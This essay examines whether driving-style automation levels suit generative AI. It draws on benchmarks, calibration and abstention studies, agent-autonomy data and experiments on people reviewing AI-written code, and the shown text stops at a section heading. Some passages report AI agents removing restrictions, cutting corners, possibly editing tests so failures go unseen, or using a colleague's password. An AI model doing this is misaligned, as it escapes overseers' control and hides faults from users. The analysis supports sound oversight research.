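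Agents that run errands have the same weakness. OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on everyday jobs and scored it at 80 per cent overall. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports scores of 98 per cent for managing volunteers before a flood and 90.4 per cent for planning meals for a parent with diabetes, so the model must have scored well below 80 on some of the other jobs. ShellBench, a test from several outside organisations, gave agents tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents in this test failed to take account of a child who needed picking up from school in 79.5 per cent of cases. In another task, they failed to recognise and conceal a confidential banking token in only 18.6 per cent of attempts, although most people would find the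 school pickup easier to remember.

### Neighbouring requests to an image model

Image models show uneven ability more clearly, because a tester can change one detail of a request and count or measure the result. Several tests from 2026 allow such comparisons within a single model. *WeGenBench* (2026) scored images on following the prompt and on spelling out the requested text. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) set editing tasks that an automatic check could mark right or wrong. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports results on long passages of English and Chinese lettering. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared edited images pixel by pixel with the single correct answer.

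| Model | Request it handled better | Score | Neighbouring request | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | Putting objects in the right relation to each other | At least 0.92 | Lettering | 0.56 | *WeGenBench* |
| Nano Banana Pro | Marking a point or filling a shape | 88.4% | Copying | 4.5% | *Image-Space Rule Discovery* |
| GPT-Image 1 | Long text in English | 0.956 | Long text in Chinese | 0.619 | *LLaDA-Image* |
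| GPT-Image-2 | Removing a shape | 50.6% | Changing a shape's size | 7.8% | Xu and colleagues |

The scores can be compared only within a row. In the last row they measure how much of the changed area was correct, at several degrees of strictness about colour, so 50.6 per cent doesn't mean that half of the removals succeeded. The copying result may partly reflect how precisely the check required objects to be positioned. Even so, a person who can remove a triangle in a drawing program can also enlarge one, and a user would have little reason to expect the model to be different.

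These tests don't yield a general rule such as "trust the layout, check the lettering". For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 prompts that they expected the best models to fail, such as a request for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and gave credit only when a picture met every hard condition. On those prompts GPT-Image-2 scored 20.8 out of 100 for lettering and 10.1 for spatial reasoning, the reverse of their order in the table. Both categories include easy and hard requests, so the scores depend on which ones the testers chose.

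An overall score can mislead too. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested models on the 48 hardest descriptions from a collection of about 7,000 photographs. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model, came first with 84.8 out of 100. It also came first among the image models in *GenOlympiad*, but with 23.9. Partial credit accounts for some of the difference, since Hu and colleagues' more lenient scoring raises the 23.9 to 40.0. Both groups set out to find difficult prompts, yet a buyer who read only one paper would form a very different idea of the model from a buyer who read only the other.

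Requests for an exact number of objects show why the boundary is hard to draw even where everyone can see what makes a request harder. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, asked for between 1 and 100 objects. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 when the prompt requested up to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100. They offer a simple model of one cause. Suppose an image has room for *M* distinguishable places, and the *n* requested objects each land in one at random. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one, so the expected number missing is roughly

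*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*M*.

If *M* is 400, an invented figure, the chance of getting the count exactly right is 89 per cent for 10 objects, 62 per cent for 20 and 13 per cent for 40. The chance falls steeply but without a sharp cutoff, so a developer who sets a limit, such as "up to 12 objects", is choosing how many errors to accept. Merging can't explain why real systems sometimes produce too many objects, and Wadhwa and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it is the main cause of counting errors.

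The layout of a picture matters as well as the number of objects requested. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), human counters found that the model Qwen-Image drew the right number of objects in 21 per cent of its pictures when asked for 12 to 30. It was right in 37 per cent of the pictures where the objects formed a complete grid and in 13 per cent of the others. The user doesn't see the layout until the model has drawn the picture.

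Failures on small edits are easier to miss. Someone who asks for a corrected date on a poster will look at the date, and may not notice that the face in the corner has changed. When the correct edit covered less than about a thousandth of the picture, the models that Xu and colleagues tested typically changed 50 to 1,400 times as much of the image as they needed to. The best model scored roughly half as well on striped backgrounds as on plain ones. In *Banana100* (2026), Nano Banana Pro almost always cropped a picture that it was only supposed to reproduce.

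Abdoli and colleagues suggest an explanation for some of this pattern. Image models learn a smooth mapping from descriptions to pixels, which suits colour and composition, but none of the systems they tested has a part that represents "exactly four" as a rule. The results in *GenOlympiad* are consistent with that. GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing a program, scored 40.8 on quantity and precision, against 17.1 for Nano Banana Pro, though its pictures were less attractive. Hu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The overall score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, while the score for spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5, even though the image model was unchanged. The boundary therefore depends on the model, prompt and surrounding software together, and a label on the model alone would miss it.

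### What it costs not to know which tasks are hard

Suppose a user gives a model 100 tasks a week. The model succeeds 98 per cent of the time on 80 of them and 60 per cent of the time on the other 20. The expected number of errors is

80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.40 = 1.6 + 8 = 9.6.

For simplicity, this example assumes that the user catches every error in the 20 tasks they have time to check. If *k* of those tasks are hard, the user catches on average 0.40 × *k* errors in the hard tasks and 0.02 × (20 − *k*) in the easy ones, which leaves 9.2 − 0.38*k* errors uncaught.

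| How the user picks the 20 tasks to check | Hard tasks among them | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every hard task | 20 | 1.6 |
| Recognises half of them | 10 | 5.4 |
| Picks at random | 4 on average | 7.7 |
| Picks only tasks that are easy for the model | 0 | 9.2 |

Checking the same number of answers removes eight errors if the user can tell the kinds of task apart, and fewer than two if not. To get down to 1.6 errors by checking at random, the user would have to check about 83 of the 100 answers. The last row is more plausible than it looks, because people tend to judge difficulty by human standards. A user who checks the olympiad problem but accepts the answer about the repair shop unchecked would have done better by choosing at random which answers to check.

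An uneven model is better than an even one with the same overall error rate for users who can see where it fails, and no worse for users who can't. A model that failed on 9.6 per cent of every kind of task would make just as many errors, and knowing about the tasks wouldn't help users choose which outputs to check, since any 20 checks would leave 7.7 errors.

A single level for the whole model can't reflect the difference between the 80 and the 20. Requiring the user to check everything would include 80 checks that together find 1.6 errors, while requiring no checks would let all 9.6 errors through.

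### Arguments against giving a model a level

There is no equivalent of a rain sensor for detecting the 20 hard tasks. The conditions that seem to matter, such as whether the prompt contains all the relevant context or whether the objects will fall into a grid, are hard to establish before the model has done the work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves out neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and operating domain. How far a generative model can recognise its own limits is a separate question, but a level cannot simply be based on the assumption that it does.

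Even a user who has learned a model's limits may have to learn them again after an update. The table gives the strict scores in *GenOlympiad* for four successive versions of OpenAI's image model.

| Hard requests | GPT-Image-1 | GPT-Image-1.5 | GPT-Image-2 | GPT-Image-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 11.4 | 10.1 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 2.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 1.3 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
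| Symbols such as circuits and music | 10.5 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 20.5 |
| World knowledge | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| All nine kinds of request | 5.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 14.9 |

GPT-Image-1.5 was better than its predecessor overall but worse on four of the nine kinds of request. With about 90 prompts of each kind, one point is roughly one picture, so most of those drops could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the uneven gains. Spatial reasoning improved sharply with the second version, but lettering did not until the third. Users do not always learn that a new version has arrived. Wadhwa and colleagues describe their commercial results as snapshots because providers can change unversioned services without notice. Their OpenAI pictures were made in early 2025 with DALL-E 3, which the company has since replaced several times.

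A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, which Simkute and colleagues list as one reason users find generative AI unreliable. The ShellBench testers ran every task three times under identical conditions, and according to UA.News even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Chance can produce roughly this result even when the success rate is high. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a task 78 per cent of the time will succeed three times in a row only 47 per cent of the time (0.78³). One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be good. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 per cent in one agent program and 38.1 per cent in another.

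Cars have these problems too. The IEEE Spectrum article notes that a self-driving car can handle the same road differently at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun, and that models go out of date as new kinds of vehicle appear. But the objections apply much more strongly to a system that accepts any job than to a car, which does one job in conditions its makers can mostly list.

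### Arguments for levels with a narrow scope

The objections assume that the level belongs to the model, but in driving it belongs to a feature, not to the car's computer as a whole. A German rail standard from 2025 applies this idea to other AI. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the standard's definition of an operating domain, in which "a given AI system, or feature thereof" is designed to function, and mentions a model that inspects photographs of welds for defects. The domain for such a model could specify the camera, the lighting and the type of joint. The paper argues that the approach could extend to every use of AI.

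Limiting a model to a narrow use at least partly answers each of the objections. The organisation can fix the version of the model, the prompt and the surrounding software, and test again whenever it changes one of them. It can restrict the inputs, so that nobody has to recognise hard tasks as they arrive. It can also measure the variation between answers. If a system makes no errors in 149 independent tests, its operator can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 2 per cent, because a system with a 2 per cent error rate would pass all the tests only about one time in twenty (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). The calculation holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones, which is reasonable to expect for photographs from one production line but not for whatever the public might type into a text box.

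However, narrowing the task can cause a model to leave out important information that falls outside it. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 text scenarios in radiology, each containing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the emergency almost every time when asked to report all significant findings, but in only 8, 9, 48 and 53 per cent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. A test that scored only the nodule work-up would not have detected these omissions.

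The effect varied a good deal. It was weaker in a parallel set of driving scenarios, and one leading model in Shin's wider sample kept reporting the emergencies whatever the instruction. The tests also used short constructed texts rather than hospital records. The problem may be easy to fix, since a separate model with an open-ended instruction to look for anything missing restored every omitted finding in a trial of 24 scenarios. Still, an operating domain that lists only the expected problems will not cover the unexpected ones, and a human radiologist who also looks at the lungs would have caught some of those without anyone planning it.

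### A translation tool, a chatbot and an image generator

A museum might use a translation tool to put its visitor notices into French. It can limit the tool to English notices of under 100 words from its own publishing system, and keep the model and prompt fixed. A program can check all of these conditions without understanding French. The tool can send any text outside the limits to a human translator, and the notice stays in English until the translator replies. A car on a bridge can't stop as easily. Within those limits, and after enough tests, the tool can reasonably work like a Level 4 feature, with nobody reading each translation before publication.

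The limits have to cover the consequences of an error as well as the form of the text. A warning about nuts in the café's cakes is short, in English and from the right system, but a wrong word could put someone in hospital, so the museum would do best to send everything from the café to a person. The rating also lapses if staff start pasting contracts into the tool, because the tests no longer reflect what it does, even though the software is unchanged. Removing the box for pasted text is safer than relying on people to remember the limits.

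Level 2 is the only SAE level that suits a general chatbot as a whole, because the user has to be ready to catch any error in any answer. This correctly describes who is responsible, but it is nearly useless as advice on how to work, since it requires the same watchfulness over a list of party games as over a dose of medicine. Users who follow it will spend most of their effort on answers that were fine, and those who notice this will probably stop following it. Some uses of the chatbot, such as turning a pasted list into a table, may well deserve a higher level, but an organisation has to define and test each such use, much as the museum did with its notices. The rating then applies to a small tool that runs on the chatbot, rather than to the chatbot as a whole.

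An **image generator** falls between the two. Many features that make a request hard appear in the prompt, including large numbers, quoted text and words like "exactly", so a program could let through requests for a mood picture of the garden and set aside a request for 23 chairs before the model draws anything. Some errors are also quick to find. Anyone can count 23 chairs in a minute, and software can compare a picture before and after an edit to show whether anything changed outside the intended area. A museum might therefore let the generator make decorative backgrounds without supervision, while a person checks each diagram.

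The reversal in GPT-Image-2's scores shows the risk of drawing those lines by type of request. "Short text" may be safe on a café sign but unsafe in a comic strip that repeats the sign in six panels, so the museum would have to test the particular pictures it makes. A designer who uses the generator for whatever comes up is in the same position as the chatbot's user.

### Does a better model remove the problem?

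As models improve, most of the unevenness across a fixed set of tasks can disappear. On GenEval, a 2023 test of image models whose prompts call for no more than four objects, the score was 0.61 when the test came out and is about 0.90 for recent models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3 per cent on a set of everyday jobs, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80 per cent on them nine months later. Unevenness is now much less of a concern for someone who needs only the abilities that the older tests measured.

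Suppose the next version succeeds 99 per cent of the time on 95 of the 100 tasks and still 60 per cent of the time on the other five. The expected number of errors drops to 2.95. A user who checks nothing can now expect fewer errors than a user of the old version who checked 20 tasks at random, though more than one who knew which 20 to check. Users who cannot tell which tasks the model is likely to fail benefit most from better models, and for many uses that benefit will be greater than that of any scheme of levels.

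The boundary still exists, but it is now harder to find by experience. With the old version, 20 random checks found about two errors a week. With the new one, they find 0.6 on average, so the user can go several weeks without seeing an error, even though the five hard tasks fail as often as before.

People also hand over new work when a model improves. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. Researchers who learned what the agents do badly and kept that work for themselves would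 raise the success rate, while those who delegated harder tasks would lower it.

If the user of the improved model also gives it 20 tasks that they used to do themselves, and it succeeds at those 60 per cent of the time, the expected errors rise from 2.95 to 10.95, which is more than the old version made. The user can also expect 12 more tasks to be done correctly, so the change may be worthwhile if errors do little harm. If errors are serious, the user needs to know which 25 tasks to check, and cannot tell this from the model's excellent record on the other 95.

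## Can a generative model tell when a person should step in?

Users who cannot tell which tasks a model will fail could still stop watching it if it warned them in time, as a Level 3 car does by asking the driver to take over. But if the car asked in only nine out of ten situations it couldn't handle, the driver would still have to watch the whole time. Conditional automation is therefore possible for generative AI only if the model warns users of nearly all its serious failures, which matters much more than how often it asks for help.

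### How a model can ask for help

A generative model can output a clarifying question or a confidence estimate, withhold an answer instead of guessing, or pause before acting. These signals differ from each other and from a takeover request in what happens when nobody responds.

| Signal | When the person receives it | What happens if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request from a Level 3 car | While the car is driving | The car reduces the risk, for example by stopping |
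| Clarifying question | Before or during the work | The work waits, or the agent gets on with other parts |
| Stated doubt | With the answer | Nothing, and the answer is there to use |
| Refusal to guess | In place of an answer | The user has no answer |
| Pause before acting | Just before the action | The action does not happen |

Stated doubt is the weakest of these because it doesn't stop the model from continuing. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can report its confidence well and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it produces.

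Agents have a large advantage over cars because they can usually wait for a person's answer, whereas a car can't leave a question open while it drives towards a closed lane. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which one person serves many agents. An agent that lacks a requirement sends a question and carries on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as extracting suppliers' prices and computing costs. If it finds the answer in existing records first, it withdraws the question.

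For most office work, the hard part is noticing that something is wrong. A model has no operating domain to check there, so it can judge only from the request, the material it can look up and its own work so far.

Some agents notice that a request is missing a detail and fill it in themselves. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to vague requests into three kinds: asking the user, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed. If a report on "last year's visitors" opens by stating that it uses the calendar year, the reader can object, though only after the agent has done the work, and a reader has no such chance if the report uses the financial year without saying so.

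### When Claude Code stops and when its users stop it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws evidence of everyday use from two sources. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, provided whole sessions, nearly all of them software work. The public API, through which other firms build Claude into their products, covered a wider range of work but showed only single tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message.

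Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were only part of the cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool and given it more ambitious jobs. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

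Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as the researchers acknowledge.

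On harder tasks, Claude Code stopped itself more. On the most complex ones it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The researchers had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
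|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
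| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the extra questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures. A simpler explanation is that a complex job contains more decisions, so an agent that paused at a fixed share of them would also ask more.

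Few of the stops in the table resemble a car's warning that it cannot handle a situation. An agent that lacks a password can stop without assessing its own abilities, because the login fails. An agent can usefully offer a choice between two approaches and then carry out the chosen one badly.

The study also doesn't report how often Claude should have stopped and didn't, which the Level 3 condition depends on. The interruptions show that such cases exist, since in about a third of them users supplied context or corrections that Claude had not obtained by asking. They can't show how common such cases are, because they include only problems that users noticed.

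In the study, about 80 per cent of tool calls on the public API came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8 per cent of calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But an agent that made 200 calls at that average rate would take one or two irreversible actions, and a warning would have to arrive before those.

Anthropic recommends that developers train models to recognise their uncertainty, and advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action. The company sells the agent, so it benefits from fewer approval prompts. All the data come from its own models, and it concedes that the findings may not carry over from software to fields such as law or medicine. People can run code to see whether it works, but checking work in those fields takes as much expertise as doing it.

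### Do agents ask when something is missing?

Controlled tests can count the questions an agent failed to ask, because the testers remove information and know what is missing. In *AM-Bench* (October 2026), agents rarely asked for clarification when the limits on what they were allowed to do were unclear, and they complied with those limits less well. The paper advises users to state in advance which data an agent may open and which changes need approval, and to distinguish permission to read a report from permission to open the records behind it. This advice is sensible, though the paper does not test it, and it gives the user a job that a Level 3 system would have to do itself.

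*LHAW* (2026) presents a method for removing information from long tasks and describes what agents did when that information was missing. Records of their work showed agents cutting corners, removing restrictions and expressing frustration with the user. An agent that removes a restriction because nobody explained it is making the kind of decision that a person should have made.

Training can improve a model's judgment of when to ask. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents when a question is worth asking, asked before answering on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across clear and vague instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of cases. If a fifth of a user's instructions were vague, such an agent would act on about three vague instructions without asking for every hundred instructions it received (0.20 × 0.144 ≈ 0.029). That rate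 would be excellent for dinner reservations but far too high if each of the three could delete a customer's records.

An agent could avoid every such miss by asking about everything, but the questions take up a person's time. Someone who runs ten agents that each ask three questions an hour, at two minutes a question, spends the whole hour answering, and necessary questions wait behind unnecessary ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examined 700 incomplete software tasks, adds that extra questions can hurt the agent's work, because the answers fill its context with irrelevant or unusable information.

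Developers also cannot expect an agent to stop needing to ask questions as it settles into a job. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that the number of questions an agent asks must grow in proportion to how long it runs, or the agent risks catastrophe. The proof depends on its assumptions, but it gives a reason to doubt that an agent that has stopped asking has learned everything it needs.

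### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A model that cannot decide when to ask for help might still estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Its confidence is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The three invented models below each answer 100 questions and get 75 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Calibrated? | Brier score | Errors found by checking 50 answers |
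|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers, 60% on the other 50 | 45 and 30 | Yes | 0.165 | 20 of 25 |
| B | 75% on every answer | 75 | Yes | 0.188 | 12 or 13, on average |
| C | 95% on every answer | 75 | No | 0.228 | 12 or 13, on average |

The last column assumes that the user checks the answers with the lowest stated confidence, choosing at random when scores tie, and catches every error in those answers. Model B is as well calibrated as model A, but it doesn't help the user choose what to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, yet gives right and wrong answers the same score. Even with model A, the user would still have to keep watching, because five of the 50 answers it is 90 per cent sure of are wrong.

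The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.81 and a right one 0.01, so a model does best on average by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requiring a probability with every answer. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Lower scores are better, and guessing among the four options with a stated probability of 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including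 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, which is also worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50 per cent.

The two best models matched the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. A single volunteer is a weak baseline, and Anthropic and Google have since replaced both models. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones in the same family, but the worst calibrated model was among Google's newest, and the most accurate model was not quite the best calibrated. A company that switches to a cheaper version of a model may therefore lose much of the warning it relied on, and it would not see the loss in accuracy scores.

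Weak models answering hard questions are much more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that answered 16 to 29 per cent of a set of ten-option questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The gap was largest when the models spread probability across the possible answers, so the wording of their answers hid their internal uncertainty.

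Other work also points to information inside models that doesn't appear in their answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in the internal activity of the models it tested, but the confidence the models stated was almost unrelated to it. When the researchers read the internal estimate and pushed the stated confidence to match, calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven. Better warnings therefore look achievable, but only for people with access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

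### Declining to guess

*ConfidenceBench* asked models for a probability every time. A takeover request is harder, because the model has to raise the problem unprompted. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined to answer definitively, including those with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24 per cent worse on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training covers. A carefully written instruction from the developer helped but did not solve the problem.

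*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detected internally that a problem had no solution but still failed to say so. This is probably because training on problems with known answers rewards correct answers but not well-judged refusals. These studies are from mid-2025 and are weak evidence of how often current models abstain, but they show that a model can become much better at solving problems while becoming worse at declining those it can't solve.

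A model may also refuse to answer for reasons other than doubt. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals on questions about the wording of well-known books came from concern about copyright, so a user who took them as warnings of likely error would have misread them.

### Image models

These studies of confidence and abstention tested text, and much less is known about whether image models can recognise a request they will get wrong. An image generator on its own returns a picture without estimating how likely it is to match the prompt. A chatbot that passes requests to the generator can ask the user which date belongs on a poster. The answer clarifies what the user wants but doesn't show whether the generator can draw 23 chairs.

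The finished picture may contain clues that a person should check it. Qwen-Image drew the right number of objects more often when they formed a complete grid, so a program could flag every picture without one. In that experiment, though, the program would have flagged about two-thirds of the pictures, and 63 per cent of the rest would still have had the wrong number of objects.

Checking the result directly works better, because software can send a faulty picture back to the image model or pass it to a person without the model having to recognise the fault. Nobody can write such a check for a request like "make it feel welcoming", but an error there does less harm.

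### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and urges other developers to do the same. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, use only the access a task requires, and stop working when its authorisation expires. Neither the companies that deploy the models nor their users can switch these requirements off.

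Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model must fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking a rule. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that Microsoft would count any violation of the code as a failure. This matters for training because rewarding only finished work encourages a model to get around obstacles. An agent that cannot open a folder should report that it could not finish, rather than use a colleague's password, so that the user learns of the problem while it is still small.

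The rule covers only obstacles that the model has recognised, so it doesn't help when an agent opens the right folder, misreads a figure and reports success. Microsoft plans to test some related behaviour. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, lists scenarios that check whether a model avoids false reassurance, and whether it stops a file transfer on request without also undoing completed steps, which the user did not request. The published examples are invented conversations, so they are weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours.

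Microsoft had not trained any model on the code when the draft came out, and it expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### Which tasks meet the Level 3 condition?

General-purpose models do not currently meet the Level 3 condition. The better ones can give useful probabilities when asked, but no study here shows that they warn users unprompted before nearly all of their serious errors, and several show that they often don't. Newer models may do better than those tested, and *CLEAT* suggests that developers can train models to give such warnings.

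Recognising errors is only one way to let people look away. If a model fails at a share *p* of its tasks and gives warning of a share *g* of those failures, the share of tasks that go wrong unannounced is

*p* × (1 − *g*).

A model that fails at 20 per cent of its tasks and flags nine in ten of those failures leaves two unflagged failures in every hundred tasks, the same number as a model that fails at 2 per cent and flags none. The second model completes far more work and is clearly the better choice when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes could do serious harm, its user must either check everything or accept the two failures, because there are no warnings to act on.

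Some narrow tasks can meet the condition today, because something other than the model's own judgement raises the alarm.

| Task | What triggers the request for help | Can the person look away? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in a program with thorough tests | A test fails | Yes, for faults the tests cover |
| Collecting files from systems with strict permissions | The system refuses access | Yes, for access; the agent may still pick the wrong file |
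| Drawing a set number of objects | Software counts them | Yes, if the count is reliable |
| Planning a trip from a vague request | The agent notices a missing detail | Yes, if it can book nothing without approval |
| Writing a letter full of names and dates | The model doubts a fact | No, someone has to read it before it goes out |
| Changing customer records under unclear rules | The agent notices that a rule is missing | No |

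The bug fix is closest to a Level 3 feature. The agent works unsupervised, the tests detect problems whether or not the agent does, and a developer who is away when a problem arises loses only time. This fails if the agent can edit the tests, because it could then remove the ones that would have revealed a problem.

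## How well do people supervise generative AI?

Users have to find any error that a model doesn't warn them about, and two experiments from 2026 suggest that they often fail. In one, programmers fixed 28 of 71 errors hidden in code that an AI agent had written for them. In the other, 143 of 1,053 testers refused to let an agent run a clearly dangerous command. Both experiments come from programming, where researchers can establish whether a reviewer was right. There is much less evidence about how well people review letters, reports and pictures.

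### Errors that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write six short Python programs with a coding agent. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most were comfortable with ordinary programming but were not experts. The agent changed the program file directly. Participants could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Each program had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

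The researchers controlled what the agent got wrong. In each round of three tasks, it wrote one correct program, one that failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem, and one with a silent error, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge of £10 and a refund of £10 would see a balance of £10 instead of zero.

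Participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent errors. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the program met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 silent errors that got through (79 per cent), they gave a rating of 4 or 5. Participants who had fixed the error were barely more confident, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

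Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked. These ratings were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they caught. People who generally rated themselves higher did not reliably check more than people who rated themselves lower.

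Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the error. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they caught it, which is consistent with more reading and thinking. Smart glasses recorded where they looked and a watch recorded their heart rate, but neither measurement reliably indicated when someone was missing an error. A program that tried to monitor a reviewer's attention, as a Level 2 car monitors its driver, would have had few reliable signals to use.

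Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got. The 43 misses divide as follows.

| What the participant did | Misses | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 | 14% |
| Checked in general terms, such as running the supplied example again | 23 | 53% |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but a different one | 5 | 12% |
| Produced output that exposed the error and did not recognise it | 5 | 12% |
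| Recognised the error and did not manage to fix it | 4 | 9% |

More than half of the misses came from people who did extra checking without deciding what might be wrong. Few participants were simply lazy. Some asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests, and got a passing result without anyone having thought about where the program could fail. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said that this shouldn't matter. The program failed when the participant tried mixing them.

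Participants had produced evidence of the error in only nine of the 43 cases. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study, who supervised a simulated space capsule, had a fixed set of readings to consult and often skipped some of them. A reviewer of generated code, however, first has to think of the test, so a reminder to check carefully would probably help less than a list of the requirements that the automatic checks don't cover.

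The study is much better evidence of how checking fails than of how often it fails. The figure of 39 per cent depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the errors in the refund task and 8 per cent in another task, a difference that the pilot sessions had not revealed. The programs were also single functions, far smaller than most real projects. The researchers chose the agent's mistakes, and errors that current agents make by themselves could be easier or harder to find.

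### After a visible failure

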